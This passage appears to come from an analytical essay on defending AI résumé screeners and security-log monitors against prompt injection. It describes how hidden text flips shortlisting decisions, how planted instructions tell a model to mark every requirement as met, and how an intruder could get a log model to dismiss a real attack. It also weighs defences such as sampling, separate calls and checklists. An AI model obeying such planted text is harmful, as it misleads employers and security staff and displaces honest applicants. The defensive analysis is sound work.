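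In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker argues that injection is usually just the means of delivering an attack. Thacker writes that in about 95 per cent of cases, the real flaw is what the software lets a manipulated model do. For example, if a malicious message makes an email assistant load an image from the attacker's server, developers can block the image even if the model still follows the message.

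The 95 per cent figure is an estimate, but the argument fits the leaks from Slack AI and Copilot. It fits résumé screening much less well, because the harmful output there is an ordinary answer to the employer's question.

Thacker makes an exception for such systems and gives the example of a model that reads security logs and raises alerts. An intruder who can get text into the logs might persuade the model to ignore a real attack. Thacker sees no architectural control that could prevent this, since having a person check everything would defeat the purpose of the tool. Developers can improve the prompt, the filters and the model's training, but have to accept some risk.

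Good architecture can still reduce that risk. For certain events, such as the creation of a new administrator account, ordinary code could raise an alert that the model cannot dismiss. But this protects only against threats that someone has written a rule for, and companies use a model partly to catch the others.

### Human review

A reviewer who reads only the model's output may have no way to notice the attack. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and in all 93 the model's stated reasons contained a new fault. Some of the reasons contradicted the decision, which might alert a recruiter. Others listed a missing qualification as present, which made the wrong decision look justified.

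Reading the original document is safer, but a person and a model may not see the same text. Breitinger and colleagues call this a *perception gap*. To detect it in research papers, Lin suggests using software to compare the text extracted from the file with the text read from an image of the page. This should catch white text and misleading fonts, but not a visible false claim.

The amount of checking people need to do depends on which answer the attacker wants from the model. If a model shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter can read those 50 résumés in full and remove any weak applicant who cheated. The recruiter won't find the good applicants who lost their places unless someone also reads some of the rejected résumés. With security logs, the attacker wants the model to dismiss the events that record the attack, along with the many harmless ones. If staff check a random 5 per cent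 of the dismissed events, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular one.

### Judging each submission separately

Assessing each applicant in a separate model call prevents one applicant's text from directly changing another's assessment. If the company combined the separate results with ordinary code, this would also stop attacks like ObliInjection, in which a single malicious review among 100 controls a shared summary.

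It also avoids order effects, which occur even without an attack. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first.

Assessing each résumé in a separate call doesn't stop an applicant's text from swaying that applicant's own assessment, as Roy and colleagues' attacks showed. If the employer interviews only the three highest scorers, an applicant who cheats their way into the top three also displaces someone else. The matrix entry F[A,B] is then 1, even though the model never saw the two résumés together. A fixed pass mark would prevent the displacement if the employer could interview everyone who reached it, but the cheating applicant would still pass.

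### "Accept" or "reject"

A model that can answer only "accept" or "reject" can't insert a phishing link or copy out a confidential document, but in these cases the attacker only wants to control that answer. The format can't rule out a harmful "accept", because "accept" is sometimes the correct answer.

Roy and colleagues' screeners had to answer in a format that code could check, but they still shortlisted applicants they should have rejected. Sahoo and colleagues required a score and a reason for each criterion in a strict format, and the hidden text still raised the scores. Code that checks only the format would have approved these results.

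A two-word answer can also hide weak judgement. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. The employer would have seen from a numerical score that something was missing.

A checklist of qualifications lets a reviewer verify more, especially if the model must quote the part of the résumé that supports each entry. Ordinary code can confirm that each quotation appears in the résumé and apply the employer's rule for combining the entries. But the model can still misjudge an entry. Without an attack, the four models identified between 26 and 87 per cent of missing qualifications when filling in such a list. Some of the planted instructions were to mark every requirement as met.

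The checklist is more useful when some of its entries can be checked against an outside record. An employer can confirm a professional licence with the body that issued it, just as the helpdesk can take the amount of a refund from its own order records. The applicant's text then cannot influence those entries, although it can still affect any that depend on the model's opinion.
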